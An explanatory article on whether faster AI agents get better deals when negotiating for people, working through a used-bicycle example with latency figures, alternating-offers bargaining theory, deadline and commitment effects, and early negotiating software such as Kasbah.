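# Speed and latency advantages when AI agents negotiate for people

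## What does it mean for one negotiating agent to be faster than another?

*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines AI agents as systems that perceive, reason and act for human principals. In a market, the principal is whoever deploys the agent, such as a shopper, a firm or a platform. Most agents are now built around a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, so they can haggle in ordinary sentences. By late 2026 people and firms had begun to delegate purchases and supplier contracts to them. Agents can answer at any hour, often within seconds, and a natural worry is that the quicker agent will get the better deal. Whether it does depends partly on what "quicker" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

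### An agent, a principal and a used bicycle

Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, imagines an agent that settles the price of a used bicycle with the seller's agent without consulting its owner. To add numbers to this example, we can suppose that Mara would pay up to $300 for a bicycle. Two people nearby, Tom and Ines, are selling the same model in the same condition. Tom would accept $200 or more, and Ines $240 or more. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each person would accept.

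The surplus is the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices, and bargaining divides it. The surplus is $100 if Mara buys from Tom and $60 if she buys from Ines. Any price between $200 and $300 leaves both Mara and Tom better off than no deal, and a price of $250 leaves each of them $50 ahead.

All three send agents and set limits. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a market where both sides delegate. A buyer can impose a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus, and a seller can restrict discounts. In this model, two agents can follow the same rule for splitting the surplus fairly and still fail to trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the item is worth. Deals can therefore fail for reasons other than speed. In the bicycle example, each agent knows its own principal's number and has to guess the others.

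### Where the time goes

Latency is the time between an event, such as an incoming offer, and the moment the agent's response takes effect. If Tom's agent asks for $260, several things may happen before a counteroffer from Mara's agent takes effect, and they take very different amounts of time.

- The messages cross a network. Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* put the average round trip in October 2026 at 14 milliseconds within Europe, 33 within North America, 70 across the Atlantic and 204 between North America and India.
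- The model reads the offer and everything that came before it. Epoch AI, a research group, timed how long models take to begin a reply with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol needed about 1.3 seconds for 50,000 tokens (word fragments; this is roughly 75 pages) and 17.4 seconds for 850,000. Those times include the network and any queue at the provider. A chat about a bicycle never gets so long, though a supplier contract with its annexes might. The later GPT-6.1 Sol was a second slower on the short input and about two seconds quicker on the long one, so a newer model is not simply a faster one.
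- The model may write hidden reasoning, text that it works through before it answers. This is usually the largest part that a machine controls. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a firm that benchmarks models, covers an OpenAI model released in September 2026 and since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra. The wait before its answer began was 3.07 seconds at the lowest effort setting, 5.91 at the default, 36.7 at "high" and 200.35 at the maximum. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 1.89 seconds with reasoning off and 45.97 at full effort. Small models can start much sooner: Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* has one, Tiny Aya Global, at 0.19 seconds.
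- The model writes its reply. GPT-6 Astra produces 45 to 49 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 55 to 69 for that Anthropic model. A message of 150 tokens, around a hundred words, therefore takes two or three seconds.
- The agent may use tools, for instance to look up what similar bicycles sold for. A single query to a database can cost little more than a network trip. Clicking through websites the way a person does is another matter. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, although each of those tasks is a whole job with many steps.
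- The agent may wait for its principal to approve. That lasts a minute if Mara has her phone in her hand and eight hours if she is asleep. Shahidi and colleagues treat the question of when an agent should act alone and when it should defer as a central design problem. It is also a policy choice for the principal.

Adding up these figures would count some time twice, because the wait that Artificial Analysis measures already includes the network trip and the reading. With GPT-6 Astra at low effort, a single reply takes roughly six seconds, three of waiting and three of writing. At maximum effort, the same message takes 3 minutes and 24 seconds. Tom and Ines could therefore use the same model and still answer more than three minutes apart.

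An eight-hour wait for approval is about two million times as long as a network trip within Europe. Anyone who wants a quicker agent would therefore change the approval rule and the effort setting long before moving a server closer to the marketplace. Network distance starts to matter once two rivals have removed the slower sources of delay, which is still uncommon for agents that reason in text.

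### Four things people call speed

In the narrow sense, one agent is faster than another if it has lower latency. Suppose Mara's agent asks the agents of two sellers, Ines and Tom, for a price at noon. Ines's agent runs at low effort and offers $270 after six seconds. Tom's agent runs at maximum effort and offers $240 after nearly three and a half minutes. If Mara's agent takes the first price under $300, Ines makes the sale and Mara pays $30 more than she needed to. If Mara's agent collects offers for five minutes before choosing, Tom makes the sale and Ines gains nothing from her agent's quick reply.

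A speed advantage is a gain that comes from lower latency with everything else equal. The noon example does not isolate one, since the two effort settings may also lead to different decisions. A clean test would keep the model and its decisions fixed and change only the latency. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a product that comes close to this, a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as the standard tier, at up to 750 tokens a second. At that top rate, the 150-token message takes a fifth of a second, and hidden reasoning should take less time too. If GPT-6 Astra reasons as fast as it writes, its 200-second wait is about 9,000 tokens, which would take 12 seconds at the Ultrafast rate. OpenAI says that real-time speed used to mean picking a smaller or more specialised model. It advertises the new tier as "turning speed into a competitive advantage"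 and lists commerce among its uses, but the commerce examples cover answering shoppers' questions and fixing checkout problems and do not mention negotiation. In August 2026 only a select group of customers had access.

A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from acting earlier in the order of moves, whether or not the agent is faster. If a marketplace requires the seller to name a price first, Tom's agent moves first no matter how slow it is. Opening at $290 might pull the final price upwards. Moving first can also be a disadvantage, because opening at $220 would give Mara $80 of the $100 surplus if her agent accepted.

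Agents also differ in how many negotiations they can run at the same time. According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent can request and compare many quotes in parallel, at far lower marginal cost than a human intermediary. If Mara's agent talks to both sellers at once, it can hold Tom's $240 offer while it finds out whether Ines will beat it. An agent that handles one conversation at a time and starts with Ines may close at $270 and never learn that Tom exists. Talking to both sellers at once helps Mara even if every reply takes ten minutes in both cases. If every buyer's agent contacts every seller, however, sellers face congestion, which Shahidi and colleagues list among the frictions that agents bring.

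A more capable model can negotiate a better price without being faster. Suppose a marketplace releases all messages on the hour, so latency cannot matter. One buyer's agent notices from Tom's messages that he is moving house on Friday and settles at $215. A weaker one misses this and settles at $250. The $35 difference is a capability advantage, a gain from better decisions when timing is equal. It is easy to mistake for a speed advantage because new models are often both more capable and faster. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If buyers using the newer model got better prices, nobody could tell from the prices alone whether accuracy or speed was the cause. Within a single model, improving decisions can also reduce speed, since more reasoning usually takes longer.

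### Where a clock enters a deal

A slow negotiator often loses only time. Mara's agent can take all afternoon if both bicycles will still be available in the evening. Latency has financial consequences when some part of the deal depends on when a message arrives, which commonly happens in three ways.

Many marketplaces rank equal offers by order of arrival, a rule called time priority. Under this rule, if two sellers both offer $250, the one whose offer arrives a hundredth of a second earlier makes the sale. An agent that habitually takes the first acceptable offer has the same effect, even without a formal rule.

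Speed also matters near a deadline. Mara needs a bicycle by six o'clock, and at one minute to six Tom's agent sends a final price of $290. If her agent needs 200 seconds to reply, it can only accept or lose the bicycle, and even the acceptance may come too late. If it needs six seconds, there is time for several more rounds. Tom's agent gains from sending its offer late only because the remaining time is short compared with the latency of Mara's agent.

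Offers can also go stale. A standing offer is one that others can accept until its owner withdraws it, and it is stale when new information has made its price wrong. Say Tom's agent has listed his bicycle at $230, and news of a rail strike raises the going price to $300. If Mara's agent accepts before Tom's agent withdraws the offer, she gets a $300 bicycle for $230. The result depends on which agent acts first, and their absolute speeds hardly matter. Traders use the word "sniping" for accepting a stale offer before it is withdrawn, while bidders in online auctions use it for bidding in the last seconds.

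### Three harms to look for

Fast replies have obvious benefits. Mara, for example, may be glad to have her bicycle by lunch. But rewarding speed could also do harm in three separate ways, each of which requires different evidence.

When speed causes a transfer, surplus moves from the slower party to the faster one. Mara still buys from Tom, but at $280 instead of $250, because her agent ran out of time. The surplus is still $100, but $30 of it has moved from Mara to Tom. Whether that is objectionable depends on who tends to be slow, and it would be hard to defend if the slow agents mostly belonged to people who could not afford better ones. Transfers can also happen without a difference in speed. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop, the price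 of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79 depending on the shopper. Instacart called its price tests limited and randomised, and ended them within two weeks of the report. An unequal price is therefore weak evidence of a speed advantage until someone has ruled out other explanations.

A worse match reduces the total surplus. Suppose Mara buys from Ines because Ines's agent answered first, and the trade creates $60 of surplus when a trade with another seller would have created $100. Changing the price can't recover the other $40. Detecting this loss requires knowing the reservation prices, or at least who would have traded with whom without the rush, which is much easier in an experiment than in a live market.

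A speed race can waste resources even when the right people trade. Suppose Tom and Ines each pay $10 for a faster tier. Their agents are again equally fast, and one of the two sellers still sells a bicycle, but together they have spent $20 on chips and electricity without either getting ahead. In this kind of competitive spending, each party's gain is mostly another's loss. Unlike ordinary investment in a better service, it does little for people outside the race. If the faster tier also let Mara finish her shopping in a minute, part of the $20 would have gone toward saving her time.

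### How far agents had spread by late 2026

The use of negotiating agents was furthest along in business purchasing. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals at scale, while companies were still working out how much authority to give them. For consumers, *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes CarEdge, a live service that uses automated negotiation to help car buyers deal with dealerships. Neither case shows that the other side also had an agent. A human salesperson takes minutes or days to answer, so an agent bargaining with one is unlikely to gain much by replying a few seconds faster.

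In ordinary retail, agents shopped more than they haggled. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that retailers were split in October over how much access to give agents. The shopping channel QVC let agents complete purchases. Tapestry sold through Google's AI tools but kept agents off its own checkout, and Amazon blocked outside agents while it built its own. When a shopper chose a Walmart item in Google's Gemini, Walmart's agent Sparky took over the basket. This was a live handoff between agents, with no sign that they bargained over price. PYMNTS estimated that about 61 million Americans begin researching a purchase with AI. Yet among shoppers who had used AI for their latest purchase, 59.7% placed the order on Amazon's site.

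Shops may not be able to keep agents out permanently. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can make purchases for its user, and won a court order blocking it. Manchon recounts that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, threw out that order in August 2026, reasoning that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers when the agent acts on the user's instruction. Amazon's lawsuit continues.

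Haggling between two consumers' agents, as in the bicycle example, was still mostly a plan. In October, Loupia reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms before sending its own agents into such negotiations, to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (Cerca News, 2026) reported a forecast by Yossi Levi, founder of the industry outlet Car Dealership Guy, that buyers' and dealers' agents will negotiate directly with each other by 2029.

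## Does bargaining theory give the faster party a better deal?

Economists usually analyse direct haggling between two parties with the model in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one of them accepts. In an extension of the model, the party that answers faster gets a better deal, sometimes most of the surplus. But this result depends on the parties losing something by waiting, and for many purchases they lose almost nothing by waiting a few seconds. In some situations, the faster party also does worse.

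### Taking turns

Suppose Tom's agent and Mara's agent are dividing the $100 surplus, and each knows the other side's reservation price. One agent names a price. The other either accepts, which ends the negotiation, or refuses and names its own price. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but every delay makes the deal worth less to both sides.

Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game, including points that the players never reach. This rules out empty threats. For example, Tom's agent can announce that $295 is its final price, but Mara's agent can ignore it if Tom would rather take a lower price than lose the sale.

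To find the split, suppose that a deal reached one round later is worth a fraction δ of its value now, and call the opener's share x. If the other side refuses the opening offer, it becomes the opener one round later and gets x, which is worth δx today. The current opener therefore has to offer δx and can keep the rest. So x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). If a deal loses 10% of its value each round, the two sides agree in the first round, and the opener gets 52.6% of the surplus and the other side 47.4%.

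The extra 2.6 points are a first-mover advantage, and they shrink as the rounds get shorter, because refusing an offer then causes less delay. But if one party makes all the offers, it gets the entire surplus.

### When one side needs longer to counter

In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) let the two players take different amounts of time to make a new proposal after refusing one. Suppose Tom's agent needs d1 seconds and Mara's needs d2, and the deal loses value for both at a rate of r per second. Waiting for Mara's agent to counter leaves a fraction a = exp(−r·d2) of the value, and waiting for Tom's leaves a fraction b = exp(−r·d1).

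Let x be Tom's share when his agent opens, and y be Mara's share when hers opens. Each opener has to offer what the other side could get by refusing, so

- x = 1 − a·y
- y = 1 − b·x

Substituting the second line into the first gives x = (1 − a)/(1 − ab).

This derivation assumes that each side makes the same demand whenever its turn comes. A proof by Shaked and Sutton, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) reproduce in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, does not need this assumption. Let m be the least that Tom could get in any equilibrium when his agent opens, and M the most that Mara could get when hers opens. If Mara's agent refuses Tom's opening offer, Mara can expect at most aM. Her agent therefore accepts anything better, and Tom is sure of at least 1 − aM. When Mara's agent opens, Tom's agent can refuse and get him at least bm, so Mara gets at most 1 − bm. Combining these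 limits shows that m is at least (1 − a)/(1 − ab). The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Tom can get no more than that when his agent opens.

When the delays are short, 1 − a is close to r·d2 and 1 − ab is close to r·(d1 + d2). The r cancels, so Tom's share approaches d2/(d1 + d2). If Mara's agent takes nine times as long to counter as Tom's, Tom gets nine tenths of the surplus. If Tom's agent can counter instantly and Mara's can't, he gets all of it.

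The table is calculated with the exact formula, assuming that each second of waiting adds a 1% chance that the deal collapses and both sides get nothing.

| Seconds to counter (Tom's agent, Mara's agent) | Who opens | Tom's share of the $100 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 18 | Tom | $90.88 | $290.88 |
| 2, 18 | Mara | $89.08 | $289.08 |
| 10, 10 | Tom | $52.50 | $252.50 |
| 10, 10 | Mara | $47.50 | $247.50 |
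| 18, 2 | Tom | $10.92 | $210.92 |
| 18, 2 | Mara | $9.12 | $209.12 |
| 200, 200 | Tom | $88.08 | $288.08 |
| 200, 200 | Mara | $11.92 | $211.92 |

With delays of 2 and 18 seconds, changing who moves first shifts the price by $1.80, while swapping the two speeds shifts it by about $80. So relative speed matters far more than who goes first, at least when both agents respond quickly relative to how long the deal stays available. When both agents need 200 seconds, about as long as GPT-6 Astra takes at maximum effort, refusing an offer carries an 86% chance of losing the deal, so whoever makes the first offer gets 88% of the surplus.

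The ratio of the two delays affects the split so much because the split settles where waiting costs both sides the same. Holding out for $90.88 exposes Tom to 2 seconds of risk, which costs him $1.80 on average, the same as Mara loses by holding out for $10.92 through 18 seconds of risk. If Tom asked for less, he would have less to lose than Mara from refusing, and his agent could push the price up.

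In equilibrium the other side accepts the first offer, so nobody waits. Tom still benefits from a faster agent because of how quickly it could respond if an offer were refused. Since the extra speed only shifts money from one side to the other, it is a poor investment for the two sides together. If both agents need 18 seconds and Tom's opens, he gets $54.49. Cutting his agent's delay to 2 seconds raises that to $90.88, and the whole gain of about $36 comes out of Mara's share. If she then buys the same upgrade, his share falls to $50.50 and they have both paid for it. Halving both delays leaves the split almost unchanged.

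### What are a few seconds worth?

Most people have no reason to care whether they buy a bicycle now or 20 seconds from now. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting 20 seconds for $100 costs about three ten-thousandths of a cent. But because r cancels, the formula still gives Tom 90% of the surplus. The algebra is right, but it's hard to believe anyone would hand over $90 to avoid such a small loss.

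The formula also assumes that prices can vary by any amount, however small. Binmore and colleagues consider a dollar that the players can divide only into whole cents. If the players are equally patient and waiting a round reduces the deal's value by less than 1%, any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium. Someone who expects 50 cents will refuse 49, because they would lose less than a cent by waiting a round for the full amount. The same reasoning works for someone who expects 90 cents or 10. Van Damme, Selten and Winter showed in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (1990) that, whatever the smallest coin, any division can be an equilibrium once the interval between offers is short enough. So if both agents keep getting faster, the model eventually stops predicting a particular price.

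Binmore and colleagues did not think this ruined the theory. They argued that what matters is whether bargainers perceive differences in time or in money more finely, and judged that it is usually money. That is plausible for people, who notice a cent but hardly notice a tenth of a second. It is less convincing for software that records time in milliseconds and prices in cents.

The risk of losing the deal is a better reason to care about seconds. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses impatience and the risk of breakdown as two separate motives for agreeing. In the breakdown version, the players don't mind waiting, but the negotiation may end after any refused offer. The algebra is nearly the same, with the probability that the negotiation continues replacing the discount factor. In the bicycle example, the negotiation could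 break down because another buyer turns up.

If the risk of losing an open deal is 1% per second, the deal lasts 100 seconds on average. The last hotel room in a city might sell that quickly on a busy night, but few used bicycles do. If an open deal instead lasts more than 50 hours on average, even an 18-second wait with the whole $100 at stake has an expected cost of less than a cent, and every whole-cent price from $200 to $300 can be an equilibrium. With delays of 2 and 18 seconds, the model therefore gives no reason to expect a speed advantage in a sale that would stay open for days. This could change if agents made markets more crowded, because a bicycle that hundreds of buyers' agents are watching may not stay available for long.

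The advantage of speed also depends on whether the risk of breakdown grows with time or with the number of refusals. In the model of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, each refusal carries a fixed probability of breakdown, perhaps because the other side loses patience. If that probability is 10%, the opener gets 52.6% whether its agent counters in 2 seconds or 18, so lower latency gives no advantage. The fast party gains only if the risk grows with each second the slow party takes to answer.

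Computing costs are another possible source of pressure, since a principal pays for an agent's reasoning. Rubinstein also solved the game for players who each lose a fixed sum per round. If the opener loses less per round than the other player, it gets the entire surplus, and if it loses more, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost of one round. Taken literally, a tiny difference in computing costs could decide who gets $100. When the two costs are equal and small, the game has many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree.

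People in laboratory experiments do not follow these models closely. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. If the other refuses, both get nothing. In theory the proposer should take nearly everything. Zwick and Mak, who survey experiments with alternating offers, write that the failure of this prediction helped prompt the early studies. According to a 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the classic experiments on private information found that it changes how people bargain, but gave no strong evidence that they play the equilibrium. Software could in principle come closer to the equilibrium than people do. But earlier negotiating programs mostly followed concession formulas instead of solving the game, so the 90% figure is best read as showing the direction in which speed moves the price when delay is dangerous.

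### Somewhere else to go

Suppose Mara can now also buy the same model from Ines for $270, which is $30 less than it is worth to her. She will then refuse to pay Tom more than $270. Without Ines's offer, Tom's fast agent would have charged her $290.88, so the offer saves her about $21.

A weaker alternative would not have helped. If Ines's price were $295, Mara would gain only $5 by walking away, less than the $9.12 Tom's agent is already leaving her, so her threat to leave would not be credible. Binmore and colleagues report that, in general, when players are equally patient, an outside option affects the price only if it is worth more than the bargain would give that player anyway. For a buyer with a slow agent, a second seller may therefore help more than a faster model.

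The calculation changes if Mara can still buy from Ines after the deal with Tom collapses. She is then sure of $30, so the two agents are bargaining over the remaining $70. Tom's agent is still nine times as fast and takes about 91% of that, or $63.61. The price is $263.61, about $6 better for Mara than if she could use Ines's offer only by choosing to leave the talks. Waiting is less risky for Mara because she loses less if the deal collapses, and that risk was the source of Tom's advantage.

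Small changes in procedure can upset these results. In the standard version, a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has one last chance to save the deal. Shaked studied markets where a player can leave right after the other side refuses. He had in mind traders who make quick, binding deals by telephone. A player can then threaten to hang up if an offer is refused. *Bargaining and markets* shows that this version can have several equilibria if the player's alternative to a deal is valuable enough, and they differ in whether the other side believes the threat. Two agents exchanging messages are probably closer to Shaked's telephone traders than to the standard version. Muthoo (1999), in the textbook chapter *Procedures*, likewise concludes that who makes offers, and when, can change the outcome significantly.

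### The last offer before a deadline

A fixed deadline makes timing matter more, because someone has to make the last offer. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) works backwards from the end of an alternating-offers game. If there is time for only one offer, refusing it leaves both sides with nothing, so the proposer can ask for everything. If there is time for two, the first proposer has to offer the other side as much as it would get by refusing and making the last offer. If the surplus shrinks by 10% per round, that is 90% of the original surplus.

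Latency affects how many offers fit before the deadline and who makes the last one. Suppose again that the deal has to close by six o'clock. Mara's agent needs 5 seconds to check an offer against her limit and accept it, but 18 seconds to work out a counteroffer. Tom's agent needs 1 second to accept and 2 to counter. If an offer from Tom's agent arrives with 12 seconds left, Mara's agent has time to accept it but not to counter. If the offer arrives at any moment between 19 and 5 seconds before six, a counteroffer can't lead to a deal, because it takes 18 seconds to make and Tom's agent needs 1 more to accept it. In theory, Tom's agent can ask for $299 in that window and get it.

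In practice, people often refuse a small share of a surplus even when the alternative is nothing, so offering $1 out of $100 is risky. Whether Mara's agent would refuse depends on how she set it up. She could tell it to reject any price above $270 that arrives in the last minute. If Tom's agent knows this rule, it has no reason to wait until then to offer a higher price.

Negotiators often reach agreement just before a deadline. Williams (1983) found that 70% of the legal cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found the same pattern in the laboratory. Pairs of people used computer terminals to divide lottery tickets within a fixed time limit, and many agreed only in the final moments. The researchers changed the game in ways that affected the terms of agreement,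 but the last-minute rush persisted. So even in a negotiation that lasts for days, much of the bargaining may happen so close to the deadline that seconds matter.

Waiting until the last moment is dangerous when message delays are uncertain. Ma and Manove model this uncertainty in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (1993). Their players can hold back an offer as long as they like, but once sent, it arrives after a random delay. In equilibrium, both sides stall early on, then make and reject offers, and agree late. Sometimes they miss the deadline and lose the surplus. On average the division is close to equal, so neither player gains much advantage over the other by taking this risk. Response times for language models vary too, so an agent that aims to deliver an offer exactly 12 seconds before the deadline could easily deliver it with 3 seconds left.

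A bargainer may even gain from not knowing how late it is. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a bargainer who cannot tell what time it is and so may reasonably refuse an ultimatum near the deadline, hoping there is still time for a better offer. The other side understands this and concedes to keep the talks from failing. The clearest version of the result concerns a choice between two courses of action, with no money to compensate the loser, so it applies only loosely to haggling over a price.

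### When it pays to be unable to answer

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of action. He pointed out that someone who is known to be out of reach can't be talked out of a position. He also wrote that a principal can gain strength by giving a human agent instructions that are hard to change, if the other side can see that they are.

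The deadline example shows how this could work for a slow agent. Suppose Mara's agent prepares a $201 offer in advance and schedules it to arrive with 6 seconds left, while Tom's offer of $299 is still open. Tom's agent can't counter in time, because it needs 2 seconds to reply and Mara's agent would need another 5 to accept. When 5 seconds remain, Mara's agent can no longer accept $299. Only Tom's agent can still accept an offer, and its only alternative to $201 is no sale. If both sides care only about money, it accepts, and Mara gets $99 of the surplus.

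Mara's agent did not need to be fast to send a late offer, since it could write the offer hours earlier. Speed would have helped it respond to something unexpected in the final seconds. The late offer also works only if Tom's agent knows how slow Mara's agent is. If Tom's agent believes that Mara's can still accept at the last moment, it may hold out, and then the bicycle deal fails.

Approval rules can have a similar effect over longer periods. Suppose Mara has authorised her agent to pay up to $220 and gone to sleep, and Tom has to sell tonight. His agent can argue all evening, but hers can't go above $220. In Rubinstein's model, a slow counteroffer weakened Mara's position because her agent had to wait to make it. Here her agent has already made its offer, and waiting hurts Tom instead. If Mara were the one who needed a deal tonight, the same rule could make her lose the bicycle.

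Binmore and colleagues follow Schelling himself in doubting that such commitments are easy to make, which is why Rubinstein's approach discards threats that a player would not want to carry out. Software may make commitment easier, since a marketplace could verify a spending cap and the hours during which it cannot change. But two commitments can conflict. If Tom has also gone to sleep and his agent cannot accept less than $280, there will be no sale, even though any price between $200 and $300 would have suited both. In a model by Crawford (1982), bargainers make commitments without knowing how hard it will be to back down. Talks sometimes fail, and making it harder to back down doesn't necessarily make failure less likely. Dutta (2023) treats Schelling's view of bargaining as a third approach, alongside alternating offers and models in which players build a reputation for stubbornness.

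Response times can also give away information. Cotet and Krajbich (2021) found that sellers accept high offers faster than low ones and reject low offers faster than high ones. A slow rejection therefore suggests that the offer was close to acceptable. An agent could leak its principal's limit in the same way if it reasons longer about close decisions. The obvious remedy is to send every reply after the same delay, which means slowing down the quick ones.

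### The seller who can cut prices too quickly

Speed can also hurt a seller who doesn't know what the buyer would pay. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase suggested that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its power over the price if it could cut that price quickly, because buyers would wait for the cut. *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1986) gives conditions under which this is true. The same logic applies to one seller facing one buyer whose valuation is private. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the seller loses all its bargaining power.

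Suppose Tom's agent makes all the offers and estimates a 60% chance that Mara's limit is $300 and a 40% chance that it is $240. If the agent could commit to never changing its price, $300 would be best. It would sell 60% of the time and gain $100 over Tom's reservation price on each sale, or $60 on average. Asking $240 would always produce a sale but would gain only $40.

Without such a commitment, if Mara refuses a high price, Tom's agent will infer that she probably has the lower limit, and its best next move is to ask $240. A buyer with the $300 limit can predict this, so she will accept the opening price only if it leaves her at least as well off as refusing and waiting for $240. Assume again a 1% chance per second that the deal collapses. If Tom's agent needs 2 seconds to cut its price, she risks little by waiting, so the most it can charge at first is $241.19, and Tom's expected gain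 is $40.40. If it needs 200 seconds, waiting is much riskier for her, and the opening price can be $291.88. Tom's expected gain is then $57.29, almost $17 more than with the faster agent.

Tom's gain reduces the total surplus from trade. If Mara's limit is $240, the slow agent has an 86% chance of losing the sale before it offers a price she could pay. The expected surplus across both possible buyers is $76. The fast agent's pricing loses about 32 cents of that, compared with nearly $14 for the slow agent's. So here speed leads to lower prices and more completed trades, but leaves the party that owns the fast agent worse off.

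Tom's loss also depends on his agent being free to make one offer after another. Admati and Perry (1987) studied a different rule, under which a player who has received an offer can take as long as it likes to respond, and the other side can't revise the offer in the meantime. A seller therefore can't hurry a buyer by cutting the price again. The buyer can show that her limit is low by waiting longer than an eager buyer would, so a quick reply marks her as eager.

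## How did earlier negotiating software handle time?

Programs have negotiated on people's behalf since the 1990s. Most were designed to follow a schedule for changing their price as a deadline approached, rather than to solve Rubinstein's game. An agent that follows such a schedule gains little by replying quickly. Speed became more useful in a series of contests that began in 2010, where the time an agent spent computing reduced the time left for bargaining.

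### Kasbah

*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) described a website at the MIT Media Lab where agents traded with one another. A seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a date to sell by. The agent opened at the desired price and lowered it to the minimum by that date, following a linear, quadratic or cubic curve that the seller chose. Buying agents did the reverse.

Chavez and Maes hoped that agents would get better prices than their owners could, partly through the agents' "edge in processing speed". The agents could not use this edge against each other, because the marketplace ran in cycles and gave each agent one turn per cycle, in random order.

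Turn order could still affect the price. In one test, an agent selling an ace of spades started at 100 and was due to reach 50 just under four minutes later. A buying agent started at 70 and was due to reach 110. After 96 seconds the selling agent offered the card at 79, and the buying agent accepted. By then the buying agent's price had risen to about 83. If it had drawn the earlier turn in that cycle, it would have offered that amount and the selling agent would have accepted, so the seller received about 4 less by moving first.

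The MIT team later changed the routine so that an agent requested the other side's current price before making an offer, and used that price if it was better than its own. The seller's agent would then have received the buyer's price of 83 and sold at that price. The change turned a small first-mover disadvantage into a small first-mover advantage, and latency caused neither.

Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report a trial of the revised system at a symposium in October 1996 in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. Over six hours, 171 visitors created 625 agents to trade mugs, watches and other goods for play money, and 510 of the agents made a deal. "Anxious" agents changed their price at a steady rate, while "frugal" buyers raised their offers little until late in the day. Anxious buyers paid about 45 units for a mug and frugal buyers about 25, but only 65% of the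 frugal mug buyers got one, compared with 90% of the anxious mug buyers. Visitors kept changing prices or deleting agents, so the trial was not a clean test of the pricing strategies. But unequal speed can't explain the gap between the two groups, because no agent ran again until all the others had run.

Users of the first version complained that their agents took the first offer that met the current price, even when a better one was available.

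### A formula for conceding

Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, turned this kind of price curve into a general formula. They had in mind agents for the departments and suppliers that prepare a customer quote at British Telecom. The share of its price range that an agent has given up by time t is

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) · (t/T)^(1/β)

where T is the deadline and κ is the share it gives up in its opening offer. At the deadline α equals 1, so the agent offers its reservation price. The exponent controls the path. With β = 1 the agent concedes at a constant rate. With β below 1 it barely moves until time has almost run out, a tactic called Boulware after a General Electric executive famous for take-it-or-leave-it offers. With β above 1 it is a Conceder and gives most of its range away early. Either kind accepts an incoming offer that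 is at least as good as the one it was about to send.

Suppose Tom and Mara give their agents an hour to agree on a price for the bicycle. Tom's agent opens at $320 and can go down to $200. Mara's opens at $180 and can go up to $300. Both have κ = 0, but Tom's agent is a Conceder with β = 2 and Mara's is a Boulware agent with β = 0.2.

| Minutes gone | Tom's agent asks | Mara's agent offers |
|---|---|---|
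| 0 | $320.00 | $180.00 |
| 15 | $260.00 | $180.12 |
| 30 | $235.15 | $183.75 |
| 45 | $216.08 | $208.48 |
| 47 | $213.79 | $215.39 |

Each range is $120 wide and the opening prices are $140 apart, so the prices meet when the two shares add up to 140/120. If s is the fraction of the hour that has passed, then √s + s⁵ = 1.167, which gives s = 0.778. The agents agree on $214 after about 46 minutes 40 seconds. If both had conceded at a constant rate, they would have agreed on $250 after 35 minutes. Two agents with β = 0.2 would also agree on $250, but not until the 54th minute. Sierra and his co-authors proved that two agents of this type always reach a deal if their price ranges overlap and they share a deadline.

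The price depends on the deadline as well as the exponent. If both agents concede at a constant rate but Mara's has to finish in half an hour, the price is $273 instead of $250.

Latency has little effect on the price with these two curves. Swapping delays of 2 and 18 seconds moves it by about 50 cents at most, compared with about $80 in the alternating-offers model, because both agents set their prices by the clock and neither concedes in response to a slow reply. Sierra and colleagues had also assumed that messages arrive instantly, which they thought reasonable because offers in their setting were infrequent. They suggested that if response time did matter, the agents could negotiate over it like any other term.

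Earlier negotiating software also used some tactics that depend on the messages exchanged rather than the time elapsed. An agent may copy the other side's last concession, or concede more as the exchange gets longer. Fast replies make such an agent concede sooner, so they can affect the price even when the deadline is far away.

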